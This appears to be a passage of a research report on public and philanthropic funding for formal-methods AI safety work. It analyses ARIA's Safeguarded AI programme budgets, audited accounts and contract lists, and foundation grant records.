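Dalrymple moved to an advisory role between the November interview and the new thesis of May 2026, and Ammann replaced him as Programme Director. She had worked on the programme since before it began, and ARIA said she had effectively been running it alongside him. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme, succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive. The new leadership therefore knew the case for verified cyber defence well, although Dalrymple had proposed the firewall before either appointment took effect.

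Ammann wrote the 2026 thesis, which divides the programme into two technical areas instead of three, so older and newer documents are easy to confuse.

| Subject | Original number | Number since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | TA1 | TA1 |
| Machine-learning organisation | TA2 | None (cancelled) |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 |

A search for "TA2" now finds two separate projects, the cancelled £18 million award for a machine-learning organisation and the £20 million cybersecurity call. Someone who confused them could wrongly conclude that ARIA had cancelled its cybersecurity work, or that it had revived the machine-learning organisation with an extra £2 million.

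### The 2026 cybersecurity calls

The first cybersecurity call opened in May 2026. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "red team" to try to break that software, at £2 million to £3 million. The red team has to be a separate organisation because a company attacking its own product would have a reason to hold back.

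The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, the red team spends a week attacking it, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA. The short cycles let ARIA set harder targets as AI improves, which would have been hard to do in the longer industrial projects. They also mean that a signed award does not fix what the team will build, so part of a grant could move from the narrow count to the middle one.

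Computing could take a large share of the money. ARIA estimates that each team, typically two to four people, will budget up to £200,000 for it per cycle. A team that started in September 2026 and completed seven cycles by the end of November 2027 could spend £1.4 million on computing, which is 40 per cent of the largest award and 56 per cent of the smallest. A philanthropic grant of the same size spent mainly on salaries would support many more researchers. Total spending therefore shows how much each funder contributes but is a poor measure of how many people work on the problem.

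ARIA expected to tell the first applicants the result by 31 July 2026 and start work on 1 September. It originally planned to review later applications about once a month, and also said so in its summary of the call. The rolling call that followed on 4 September uses quarterly batches instead. It is open only to blue teams, again at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. ARIA set the first cut-off for 31 October and planned to tell applicants the result on 30 November. In late November, ARIA's list of opportunities, *Funding*, still included the rolling call with the same £20 million.

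ARIA has not yet formally announced the winners of the first call. On 3 December 2026, it said it would announce them "in the coming months" and had not set dates for the next batch. It has evidently chosen some projects, because elsewhere it describes eight in cybersecurity.

Eight projects is more than ARIA planned for. If all eight were blue teams from this call, they would cost at least £20 million based on the advertised minimum award, leaving nothing for the red team. If one of the eight were the red team, the total would be at least £19.5 million, leaving almost nothing for the rolling call. ARIA may have made smaller awards than it advertised, paid for some of the projects from another call, or found more money. The signed awards would show which of these happened.

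### How far the £59 million can be trusted

An announcement is good evidence of what a funder intends. The £59 million plan shows that in 2024 ARIA meant to make formal-methods AI safety a large programme. Its funding calls show that it later shifted its plans from a specialist organisation and industrial pilots to general tools and cybersecurity.

The figure is also a rough upper limit. ARIA can spend less than it announces, because it may decide to fund nobody, but it can also spend more on a particular strand. In the notice for the theory call, ARIA reserved the option of adding money, scope and time to any contract. That call covered only 12 months, but ARIA still listed many theory projects as active in September 2026, so the £3.5 million is probably not the full cost of the theory work.

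The £59 million headline figure is an even looser limit for the revised programme. The five early calls come to £27.5 million, the money moved to tools to £18 million and the cybersecurity call to £20 million, for a total of £65.5 million, or £6.5 million more than the headline figure. Either ARIA will spend less than it announced on at least one part, or its budget has grown but the figure on its website has not changed. For example, if the cybersecurity call funded three blue teams and a red team at the lowest advertised prices, it would cost £9.5 million and the total would be £55 million.

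The cancelled £18 million shows why none of these sums can be treated as money promised or paid to researchers. In the summer of 2025, it made up almost a third of the £59 million and had its own published call, deadline and conditions, so it belonged in any total of ARIA's plans. But ARIA had signed no agreement for the money and could withdraw all of it without breaking a contract. No organisation received any of it for the planned research. The only money attached to the idea was the £1 million set aside for writing proposals.

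ARIA moved the £18 million from the cancelled award to tools, so adding that award to the new tooling awards would count the same money twice. The headline figure was £59 million both before and after the cancellation, so readers cannot spot the double counting from that figure alone.

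## ARIA's audited accounts: what had been spent by March 2026

By 31 March 2026, ARIA had recorded £16.877 million of research spending on Mathematics for Safe AI, the opportunity space that then contained Safeguarded AI. That is about 29 per cent of £59 million. By then, about half of Safeguarded AI's planned time had passed.

The figure is the sum of two entries in note 4 of ARIA's 2025–26 accounts, which breaks down research spending by opportunity space. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) gives the same amount for the earlier year.

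| Period ending 31 March | Mathematics for Safe AI | All ARIA research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (from January 2023) | £0 | £0 | – |
| 2025 | £2.323 million | £16.517 million | 14.1% |
| 2026 | £14.554 million | £128.471 million | 11.3% |
| Total | £16.877 million | £144.988 million | 11.6% |

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023/24* (2024) covers the agency's first 14 months, in which it awarded no grants, so there is no earlier research spending to add. ARIA spent £8.6 million in that period, nearly half of it on staff and the rest on setting up and running the organisation. The closest item to research spending was £120,000 for advice on research and development, which ARIA later relabelled as programme development and kept among its running costs. Dalrymple joined in October 2023, so the cost of designing Safeguarded AI falls partly in this period, and none of it appears in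 the table.

Spending on Mathematics for Safe AI grew sixfold between 2024–25 and 2025–26, while ARIA's total research spending grew almost eightfold. The space fell from second to fifth in spending, behind computing hardware, climate measurement, robotics and brain interfaces. Its smaller share is weak evidence that ARIA's priorities changed, because it mostly reflects the timing of spending. Two other spaces, on plants and on managing the climate, recorded nothing in 2024–25 and £21.2 million between them in 2025–26.

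### What the figure includes

The £59 million is for one programme, but the accounts cover the whole opportunity space, including any seed awards outside the programme. Every £1 million spent on such awards would lower the 29 per cent figure by 1.7 percentage points. The effect is probably small, because the 27 seed agreements ARIA signed across all its spaces in 2024–25 were worth £15 million, about 5 per cent of that year's £295 million total.

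ARIA also counts costs directly attributable to research projects, such as workshops and work by partner organisations. It excludes general running costs, which came to £23.7 million in 2025–26 and covered staff, offices, communications and the outside specialists who help manage awards. The division is not entirely clear-cut, because some workshop costs also appear under running costs.

Sharing out the running costs in proportion to research spending would add about £2.0 million to Mathematics for Safe AI for 2024–25 and £2.7 million for 2025–26, bringing its two-year total to about £21.5 million. That total would be a fair estimate of what the work cost the taxpayer, but the wrong figure to compare with the £59 million, which ARIA said would go to researchers and engineers. It would also be a poor match for a foundation's list of grants, which leaves out the foundation's own salaries.

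The £16.877 million may leave out some help that Safeguarded AI teams received, so it is not a strict upper limit on what ARIA spent in this area. ARIA pays "Activation Partners", organisations that help researchers build prototypes, start companies or find collaborators, and it reports their £21.0 million over the two years as a separate item. One of them, the engineering firm Amodo Design, supports more than 55 teams across all the opportunity spaces. The accounts do not divide that support between spaces.

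The figure may contain some tax as well, because ARIA is not registered for VAT and reports all its expenses with VAT included.

A bigger limitation for this comparison is that note 4 breaks spending down only by opportunity space. The £16.877 million covers category theory, software tools, industrial pilots and social science, so readers cannot tell from the accounts how much of it belongs in the narrow, middle or broad count.

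### Recorded cost and cash paid

ARIA usually pays in arrears. At the end of March 2026, it had recorded £28.7 million of research costs across the whole agency that it had not yet paid, about a fifth of all its research spending to date. If the same proportion applied to Mathematics for Safe AI, ARIA would have paid about £13.5 million of the £16.9 million. A year earlier, the unpaid proportion was more than half, so the £2.3 million for 2024–25 may represent little more than £1 million in cash.

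The unpaid part is also the least certain. In the 2024–25 accounts, ARIA said it based this amount on claims it had verified. A year later it was also estimating the cost of work for which no claim had arrived. ARIA corrects any errors it finds in these estimates in the following year's accounts, so a mistake in the March 2025 estimate would have moved spending from one year to the other without changing the two-year total of £16.877 million. Only a mistake in the March 2026 estimate would make that total wrong.

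Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, concluded that both years' accounts gave a true and fair view, and had no further observations. His opinion covers the accounts as a whole, and he looks for errors large enough to influence a reader's decisions. An audit of an agency that spent £152.3 million in a year might miss a few hundred thousand pounds recorded under the wrong opportunity space. The figures in note 4 are much more reliable than any announcement, but less precise than their three decimal places imply.

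### Why spending lagged behind the budget

Part of the explanation is that ARIA signed its early agreements late in the accounting year, leaving teams too little time to spend much of the money before the accounts closed. It had hoped to have six programmes under way by December 2024, but changed its timetable after its first experience of tendering and had only three under way by March 2025. The total value of its signed agreements rose from £100 million in October 2024 to £295 million at the end of March 2025.

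Safeguarded AI's largest early call, £14.2 million for software tools, closed on 9 April 2025, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. That was nine days after the period covered by the 2024–25 accounts ended, so none of that money could have contributed to the £2.3 million.

Awards also run for more than a year. The social science contracts last 18 months, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, and the tooling projects last 27 or 30 months. A 30-month project that started in October 2025 and spent its award evenly would have spent only a fifth of it by the end of March 2026.

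The change of plan delayed two large sums. ARIA did not move the £18 million from the cancelled machine-learning organisation to tools until four months before the year ended, and it did not open the £20 million cybersecurity call until May 2026. The two sums make up most of the £59 million, but little or none of either could have been spent by March. The five calls that ARIA had opened by early April 2025 totalled £27.5 million, and £16.9 million is about 61 per cent of that.

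Safeguarded AI's spending does not look slow by ARIA's standards. In March 2026, research teams had spent about 28 per cent of the £514.1 million in ARIA's active research agreements, leaving £370.4 million. Safeguarded AI had spent 29 per cent of its budget, but ARIA had not yet awarded all of that budget, so the share of signed awards spent was probably higher.

### What it would take to spend the rest

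After March 2026, £42.123 million of the £59 million remained, with 21 months to go until the end of 2027:

£42.123 million ÷ 21 = £2.01 million a month, or £24.1 million a year.

In 2025–26, ARIA spent £1.21 million a month across the whole opportunity space. Spending would therefore have to rise by about 65 per cent immediately and stay at that level. An immediate rise is unlikely, because ARIA planned for the first cybersecurity teams to start on 1 September 2026. The last row of the table assumes spending stayed at the 2025–26 rate until then.

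| Spending from April 2026 | Monthly rate | Total by December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged from 2025–26 | £1.21 million | £42.3 million |
| Even rate that uses the whole budget | £2.01 million | £59 million |
| Unchanged until August 2026, then enough to use the whole budget | £1.21 million, then £2.25 million | £59 million |

If nothing changed, about £16.7 million would be left over. The cybersecurity call alone could use up that money if ARIA awarded the full £20 million, the teams spent all of it by the end of 2027 and the older projects kept up their pace. The last condition is doubtful, because the industrial pilots were due to end in March 2026 and ARIA listed seven of its 22 theory projects as closed in August. But the extra money for tools would increase spending, so the programme could plausibly come close to £59 million or fall well short of it.

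Even ARIA finds its spending hard to predict. In January 2026, with less than three months of the accounting year left, it expected to spend about £150 million across the agency, give or take £15 million. It spent £152.3 million, close to the forecast, but the wide margin reflects how readily ARIA changes or stops projects. An underspend on Safeguarded AI could mean that teams were slow to hire or that ARIA had closed weak projects early, as it intends to do, and the total alone would not show which.

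At the end of March 2026, ARIA held £13.1 million in cash for all its programmes together, which is less than the £42.1 million remaining for Safeguarded AI alone. Its liabilities exceeded its total assets by £13.2 million. This is not a sign of financial trouble, because DSIT funds ARIA year by year and had already approved its grant for 2026–27. But the last nine months of Safeguarded AI fall in 2027–28 and depend on a later grant.

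### A possible break in the series

The next accounts may not report Safeguarded AI under the same entry. ARIA still listed the programme under Mathematics for Safe AI in June 2026, but by August had moved it to Trust Everything, Everywhere, where the programme page still listed it in December. The 2025–26 accounts describe the position before the move.

According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the nearly £50 million programme of that name is also part of the new space. The programme had barely started by March 2026, when the accounts showed only £322,000 for the whole space. It will probably spend much more in 2026–27.

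Suppose that in 2026–27 ARIA spends £24 million on Safeguarded AI and £10 million on Scaling Trust, and reports both under Trust Everything, Everywhere. The entry for that space would rise from £0.3 million to £34 million, while Mathematics for Safe AI would fall from £14.6 million to almost nothing. Anyone who followed only the old name would conclude that ARIA had abandoned the work in the year it spent most on it. Counting the whole new entry as formal-methods AI safety would overstate that spending by £10 million, because Scaling Trust is a different programme.

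ARIA has published its accounts every July so far, so the 2026–27 accounts should appear in July 2027. Each set includes the previous year's figures, so readers should be able to see whether ARIA has moved the old spending along with the programme. If it has, the 2025–26 figure for Trust Everything, Everywhere will change from £0.322 million to as much as £14.876 million. If that figure stays at £0.322 million while the 2026–27 figure rises sharply, the two years will not be comparable. In either case, the accounts could combine two programmes in one sum, and only the individual contracts would show how to separate them.

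## ARIA's contract lists: who was promised how much

By 30 June 2026, ARIA had signed agreements worth about £40.3 million under the Safeguarded AI programme and £7.8 million in the rest of the programme's opportunity space, or about £48.1 million in total. These figures are the sum of 66 awards in ARIA's quarterly lists and later increases to some of them. Unlike the accounts, the lists name most recipients, so they can also be used to estimate how much of the money pays for formal methods.

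Each list has four parts: calls that ARIA expects to open in the next three months, new awards above £25,000, amendments worth more than half of a contract's original value, and payments above £25,000. ARIA labels each new award, using "Safeguarded AI Programme" for awards under the £59 million programme and "Mathematics for Safe AI Opportunity Space" for seed awards outside it.

### New awards by quarter

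ARIA's *Reporting and policies* dates the programme's first awards to July–September 2024, so earlier lists aren't relevant. The table leaves out October–December 2025 and July–September 2026. The number of awards is in brackets.

| Quarter | Safeguarded AI Programme | Mathematics for Safe AI Opportunity Space |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | £5.256 million (21) | – |
| October–December 2024 | £1.163 million (3) | – |
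| January–March 2025 | £5.063 million (11) | – |
| April–June 2025 | £3.434 million (7) | £1.475 million (3) |
| July–September 2025 | £14.781 million (9) | £2.944 million (10) |
| October–December 2025 | Missing | Missing |
| January–March 2026 | £0.186 million (1) | – |
| April–June 2026 | – | £0.202 million (1) |
| Total | £29.883 million (52) | £4.621 million (14) |

The first row leaves out one entry that is almost certainly a duplicate. The July–September 2024 edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) lists an Oxford grant of £89,484 twice, with the same date and length. It has four Oxford entries for the programme, but ARIA names only three theory projects led from Oxford.

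ARIA had offered up to £3.5 million for the theory teams' first year, but the 22 awards it signed in 2024 were worth £5.5 million, so the announced figure was not a firm limit. The total includes a late award to University College London (UCL), which appears in the October–December edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). One of the Oxford grants runs for two years, but the others all run for one.

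ARIA's agreements for the industrial pilots total £4.8 million, less than the £5.4 million it had advertised. It signed nine agreements under the programme between 17 December 2024 and 26 February 2025, the same as the number of pilot teams. Two of them are with Oxford. Eight are in the January–March edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), and the ninth, £818,134 to the software company Hash, is in the previous edition.

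Most of the remaining awards from early 2025 are harder to connect to a call, because the lists give no project titles. The April–June edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), for example, lists £1,150,801 for the University of Warwick and £497,156 for the forecasting company Metaculus, and describes both as "Research and Development".

### July to September 2025

ARIA signed about half of the programme's £29.9 million in one summer. The July–September edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) has these programme awards:

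| Recipient | Award | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Obsidian Systems | £3,998,455 | 27 |
| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | 42 |
| Hash | £3,039,947 | 30 |
| Topos Research UK | £1,439,364 | 27 |
| Topos Institute | £1,140,529 | 27 |
| Zeroth Research | £994,424 | 15 |
| UCL | £759,728 | 21 |
| Recursive Safeguarding | £106,750 | 3 |
| Manufacturing Technology Centre | £99,975 | 3 |
| Total | £14,781,193 | |

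The first five, worth £12.8 million, probably came from the £14.2 million call for a software platform and user interfaces. Their dates fit, and four of them last 27 or 30 months, as the call required. The two Topos bodies, one British and one American, are non-profits that apply category theory. They signed on the same day for the same length of time, so they may be one team. The two three-month awards fit the timetable for writing proposals for the machine-learning organisation that ARIA later cancelled.

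The list gives January 2029 as the end date for the agreement with Ink & Switch, a software research laboratory. That is a year after the programme is due to end. Either ARIA made a typing error or some of the £59 million will pay for work after 2027. If the date is correct, some of any underspend at the end of 2027 would be money due to be spent later.

ARIA also signed most of its seed awards that summer. It had planned to spend up to £5 million on seeds in this space, and no more than £500,000 on each.

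| Recipient | Award | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | £499,977 | 6 |
| Ashgro | £417,729 | 18 |
| Ashgro | £397,258 | 12 |
| Ashgro | £343,754 | 15 |
| An unnamed individual | £299,760 | 12 |
| Cross Compass | £280,239 | 24 |
| Meridian Impact | £272,729 | 9 |
| Galois | £177,006 | 8 |
| Deducto | £167,731 | 6 |
| University of Oxford | £87,889 | 18 |
| Total | £2,944,072 | |

The largest award went to Redwood Research, an American AI safety laboratory that is best known for research on keeping control of models that may be working against their users, not for formal methods. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers money for projects with no legal body of their own. Its three awards make up 39 per cent of the quarter's seed money, and ARIA does not name the researchers who receive this money through Ashgro.

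The other four seed awards went to universities. Glasgow, Manchester and Oxford received £1,474,844 between them in June 2025, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received £202,324 a year later.

### The increases of 2026

The lists for the first half of 2026 show only two new awards with either label: the MIT seed and £186,017 to Timaeus, an AI safety research group. ARIA was also adding large sums to contracts it had already signed, so counting only new awards would greatly understate its funding for the area.

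ARIA does not label amendments by programme, but it gives the size of each increase and the new total. Subtracting one from the other gives the contract's earlier value, which often matches a labelled award. Galois, an American company that specialises in formal verification, is an example from the April–June edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026):

£3,384,131 − £3,207,125 = £177,006.

That is the value of Galois's seed award to the pound. The same subtraction also rules out irrelevant amendments, such as an increase for Southern Cross University in the same list, which traces back to a £1,035,718 award for climate cooling.

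| Recipient | Original award | Value by June 2026 | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | £818,134 | £6,508,662 | Programme |
| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | £4,915,284 | Programme |
| Galois | £177,006 | £3,384,131 | Opportunity space |
| Topos Research UK | £475,116 | £1,925,340 | Programme |
| University of Birmingham | £623,522 | £1,509,790 | Programme |
| Topos Institute | £304,866 | £994,002 | Programme |
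| Total | £5,600,665 | £19,237,209 | |

The figures for Hash, Ink & Switch, Galois and Birmingham match exactly. Hash's increase was to its pilot contract, not to the £3.0 million tools agreement it signed later. The two contracts total £9.5 million, making Hash the largest recipient by a wide margin.

ARIA's lists show two increases for Topos Research UK. The January–March edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists the first, to £1,072,446. Subtracting the increase from that total gives a starting value that differs by £30 from the 2024 theory award. The second increase, in May, starts from exactly £1,072,446.

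The Topos Institute's May increase is harder to match to an award. It started from £617,188, but neither of the institute's two awards is that size. The larger was already worth more than the new total, so the increase must belong to the smaller one, for theory. ARIA must have added £312,322 to that award earlier. An increase of that size has to be listed, so it was probably in the missing October–December 2025 edition.

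Two other increases in the April–June 2026 list have no matching award in the available editions. A UCL grant rose from £1,005,000 to £2,175,237, and a University of Michigan grant rose from £547,890 to £848,977. UCL also has ARIA grants for plants, climate and brain implants, so its grant may not be for Safeguarded AI. Michigan has no award in any available edition. The £48.1 million excludes both grants. They would add £3.0 million if both were for Safeguarded AI and ARIA first signed them in the missing quarter.

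The six matched contracts grew by £13.6 million in total, about three quarters of the £18 million that ARIA moved from the cancelled organisation to tools. Most of the growth came in the months after the move. Much of the £18 million probably went to these contracts, though ARIA does not state the source of any increase. The Hash and Birmingham increases may instead be extensions of successful pilots, which ARIA had said it might offer.

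Galois's contract is now worth 19 times its original value and almost seven times the limit for a seed. ARIA signed the increase on 8 June 2026, while its first cybersecurity call was still under way, so the money probably did not come from that call. The increase may come from the programme's budget, although the original award did not. The table keeps the original label because no later document replaces it.

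After these increases, Hash, the two Topos bodies, Ink & Switch, Obsidian Systems and Galois account for about £27.3 million, or 57 per cent, of the £48.1 million. Dozens of universities, companies and non-profits share the rest.

### How much of the £59 million is left

After June 2026, ARIA had £18.7 million of the £59 million left to award if Galois's increase is not programme money, or £15.5 million if it is. Both amounts are less than the £20 million ARIA advertised for cybersecurity. It could still award the full £20 million if it closed some projects early and reused their money, or if its budget has grown.

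The awards to the first cybersecurity teams should be in the missing July–September edition, and could soon make the £48.1 million figure out of date. In its April–June 2026 list, ARIA also expected to open a £10 million rolling call in the following months for Safeguarded AI and the Scaling Trust programme together. It did not divide that sum between them, so the full amount can't be counted as Safeguarded AI funding.

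The programme's spending also looks less slow when measured against signed awards rather than the budget. By the end of March 2026, the labelled agreements and their known increases were worth £35.2 million. Recorded spending in the opportunity space was about 48 per cent of that, compared with 29 per cent of the £59 million budget.

### What each count keeps

The lists contain no project titles, so an estimate has to rely on ARIA's descriptions of its calls and what is known about the recipients. The table gives the most plausible classification of the £48.1 million.

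| Group | Contract value | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £7.7 million | £7.6 million | £7.6 million | £7.7 million |
| Tools | £14.5 million | £12.8 million | £14.5 million | £14.5 million |
| Industrial pilots and their increases | £11.4 million | £0 | £6.6 million | £6.6 million |
| Other programme awards | £6.7 million | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Galois | £3.4 million | £0 | £3.4 million | £3.4 million |
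| Other seed awards | £4.4 million | £0 | £0 | £1.8 million |
| Total | £48.1 million | £20.4 million | £32.1 million | £33.9 million |
| Share of contract value | 100% | 42% | 67% | 70% |

Rounding accounts for the small difference in the last column.

ARIA wanted the theory teams to define their languages for world models and proofs in a single dissertation-length document. If every team contributes to it, all their work belongs in the narrow count except one small project on the philosophy of applied category theory.

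A sceptic could reasonably object that titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" describe pure mathematics, whatever ARIA hopes to do with it. Only four of the theory projects have titles that clearly refer to certificates, verified machine learning or another direct part of a guarantee for AI. Their awards total between £1.2 million and £1.8 million, depending on which Oxford grant belongs to which project. Counting only these four of the theory projects lowers the narrow total to about £14 million.

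The £12.8 million for tools is in the narrow count because ARIA originally commissioned a platform for proving things about AI systems. Ink & Switch's extra £1.7 million is in the middle count because ARIA had by then widened the platform's purpose to software and hardware in general. The increases for Hash and Birmingham are in the middle count for the same reason, whether they pay for tools or extended pilots. The original £4.8 million for pilots is excluded because the teams were to produce studies, data and test problems rather than proofs.

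Several of the other programme awards are plainly outside formal methods. The AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Institute for Law & AI, Metaculus and two policy institutes together received £1.9 million. One of the two, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, received £85,560, apparently for a planned report on a "Flexible Hardware Enabled Guarantee Mechanism". The report's description doesn't mention proof, although a keyword search for "guarantee" would find it.

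It is uncertain whether the remaining £4.8 million in this group funds formal methods. It includes awards to Warwick, Zeroth Research and UCL, and a second award to Birmingham. The lists do not give the purposes of these awards. The table excludes them for lack of evidence that they fund formal methods, but some could well qualify.

Galois is in the middle count because its main business is verifying software and ARIA funded it for AI safety. The five university seeds, worth £1.8 million, are in the broad count because they probably support mathematical theory, which is a weaker reason. Redwood's award is excluded because the lab does not specialise in formal methods. It could still take on a formal project, so a published description of its work could justify including the award. Ashgro's seeds are excluded for lack of information.

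The possible totals therefore vary widely. Counting only the theory and tools awards that clearly fit gives about £14 million under the narrow count, £16 million under the middle one and £22 million under the broad one. Counting everything except the awards that look clearly unsuitable gives almost £46 million under all three counts. ARIA could narrow the range considerably by adding a project title to each line of its lists.

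### Traps in the lists

Values in the July–September 2024 list exclude VAT, while later award values include it where it applies. ARIA excluded VAT from amendment values until at least September 2025 and included it from January 2026. The change probably has little effect on the 2024 total, because every Safeguarded AI award in that list is a grant, and grants do not usually attract VAT. Topos Research UK's award has almost the same value in 2024, when VAT was excluded, as in 2026, when it was included.

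Contracts for services may include VAT. If Hash's £3.0 million agreement includes it at the full rate, about £507,000 is tax, which leaves the company about £2.5 million to spend. A university could normally spend all of a £3.0 million philanthropic grant on research.

Amended contracts are easy to count more than once, because each new total includes the previous one. Topos Research UK's theory agreement appears in three lists, at £475,116, £1,072,446 and £1,925,340. Adding these gives £3.5 million, but the agreement is worth £1.9 million. Hash's £44,099 letter of intent of June 2025 could also be counted twice, because the company may have used it to start work before signing its £3.0 million contract. The totals here include both, so they may be £44,099 too high.

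ARIA lists an amendment only if it is worth more than half of the contract's original value, so larger contracts can have larger unlisted increases. For example, ARIA could add almost £2 million to Obsidian's £4.0 million contract without listing the change.

The £25,000 threshold can keep whole groups of awards off the list. In autumn 2025, ARIA planned to spend £200,000 on about ten preliminary projects for Trust Everything, Everywhere, the opportunity space that later included Safeguarded AI. If each project received about £20,000, none would need to be listed.

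The threshold affects payments even more, because a large award can be paid through many small invoices. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification had a 12-month theory grant of £334,686 that began in August 2024. By the end of September 2025, the listed payments to it totalled £162,496, less than half of the grant. Each was between £25,000 and £30,000, so slightly smaller invoices would not have been listed. ARIA may have paid the rest through such invoices, or it may not have paid it yet.

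Payments also lack a programme label. ARIA describes almost all of them as "Research Funding" for a "Research Project", so it is hard to tell which programme a payment belongs to when a university has grants from several. Hash received ten listed payments worth £598,582 between April and June 2026. All of its known ARIA contracts are for Safeguarded AI, so the whole sum counts as spending on that programme, but the list doesn't show how much was paid under each contract. ARIA's June 2026 payment of £60,000 to the Atlas Computing Institute, a non-profit that promotes formal specification, is listed only as event sponsorship. It could be relevant spending, but no labelled award matches it.

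Totals should exclude planned calls, since ARIA warns in every list that its plans are not commitments. ARIA forecast a Safeguarded AI call with a budget of "circa £30-50M" in two successive lists in 2024. Adding the two forecasts would give up to £100 million, but the tools call that followed was worth £14.2 million.

ARIA removed the recipients' names from three awards to individuals, worth £419,070 in total. Two are 2024 theory grants, and their recipients are probably the two independent researchers ARIA names among its theory project leads. The recipient of the third, the £299,760 seed award, can't be identified, so it is impossible to check whether a private donor also supports that person's work.

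Ashgro creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. It has received a theory grant from 2024 and three seed grants, together worth £1.5 million. The theory grant probably supports the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at that non-profit, leads one of the theory projects, and almost every other project has its own award. Nothing similar indicates whom the seed grants support. If a foundation also lists a grant to Ashgro, the sponsor's name alone doesn't show whether the two funders are sharing the cost of one project or paying for two unrelated ones.

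## Funders' grant lists: the philanthropic money that can be identified

Funders' published records show one philanthropic grant that clearly belongs in the narrow count, worth $128,000. Philanthropic grants in those records that fit the broad count total about $35.4 million, and 98 per cent of that comes from the trading firm XTX Markets, its founder Alex Gerko, or a fund whose founding donor is XTX.

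Both totals are minimums. They cover the 2024 and 2025 main rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make, and the first awards of the AI for Math Fund. They also include one grant from Manifund, a website where donors fund researchers' proposals, and one possible grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. They include no grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute's own lists or Schmidt Sciences. All three fund AI safety research, and any of them may have paid for relevant work.

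### What a keyword search finds

None of the obvious search terms ("verification", "formal methods", "provable", "guaranteed safe", "theorem proving" and "Lean") appears in the name or purpose of any grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) or *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF gives "General support" as the purpose of every grant, sometimes followed by the project's name, so a search works only if the recipient's name contains the term. The Topos Institute, one of the category theory groups that ARIA pays, is in both lists, but only someone who already knew its work would notice it.

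The search terms work better on the AI for Math Fund, run by the American non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. *AI for Math Fund* (2025) announces 29 awards and lists 28 titles. "Theorem proving" appears in four titles and "Lean" in three, including LeanTutor and LeanAide. The other four terms match no titles. The search misses three quarters of the list, including "Copilots for Isabelle", although Isabelle is a proof assistant much like Lean.

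Searching for "verification" also returns the wrong projects, because AI governance researchers use the word for checking that a company or country is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on the computing power it uses to train a model. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, for example, is a proposal about cryptographic evidence of how a model was trained, which would not show that the model behaves safely.

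### The grants and their totals

| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Date | Stated purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Mirco Giacobbe | $128,000 | November 2025 | "Formal Certification Technologies for AI Safety" | Narrow |
| Open Philanthropy | Atlas Computing | $100,000 | Uncertain | "exploration and proposal development" | Possibly narrow |
| SFF | Topos Institute | $213,000 | 2024 | "General support" | Broad |
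| SFF | Topos Institute | $220,000 | 2025 | "General support" | Broad |
| SFF | Three theory groups (five grants) | $1,080,000 | 2024–25 | "General support" | Possibly broad |
| AI for Math Fund | 29 projects | $18 million | 2025 | AI tools, data and research for mathematics | Broad |
| Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million | 2025 | Making Lean easier to use | Broad |
| Alex Gerko | Mathlib | $5 million | 2025 | Expanding a library of mathematics in Lean | Broad |
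| XTX Markets | Imperial College London | £5 million ($6.8 million) | October 2026 | A laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics | Broad |

The University of Cambridge gives the AI for Math Fund's $18 million as £13.2 million, a rate of about $1.36 to the pound. All conversions here use that rate.

| Count | Clear entries | With possible entries, since ARIA's programme began | With possible entries, all years |
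|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.13 million | $0.13 million | $0.23 million |
| Middle | $0.13 million | $0.13 million | $0.23 million |
| Broad | $35.4 million | $36.5 million | $36.6 million |

The clear entries total about £94,000 under both the narrow and middle counts, and £25.9 million under the broad one. The middle count adds nothing to the narrow one because no grant in the table has the stated aim of verifying software or hardware for safety or security reasons.

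All the clear entries date from after the start of Safeguarded AI, so the last two columns differ only by the Atlas Computing grant, whose date is uncertain. Donors may still have funded the field before 2024. The all-years total includes none of the $21.29 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in its late-2023 round.

These figures show money awarded or recommended, which may differ from the money paid. SFF's figures need the most care, because SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete a grant that proves difficult or slow to arrange. Some organisations also receive a "Speculation Grant", an advance that SFF pays before a round ends. Topos received $120,000 of its $213,000 for 2024 this way, so adding the advance to the recommendation would wrongly give a total of $333,000.

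In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. They make up $20,000 of Topos's $220,000. Across the 2025 round, they account for about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended, or more than a quarter.

Topos's two grants amount to 0.8 per cent of the $53.3 million that SFF recommended in the two rounds.

### One clear grant

Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that copies grant records from funders' websites, lists the $128,000 grant for Mirco Giacobbe. The grant's title mentions both formal certification and AI safety, so the grant appears to meet the tests of method and purpose, though a title is thin evidence of what a project will deliver. The record doesn't show whether one donor or several supplied the money.

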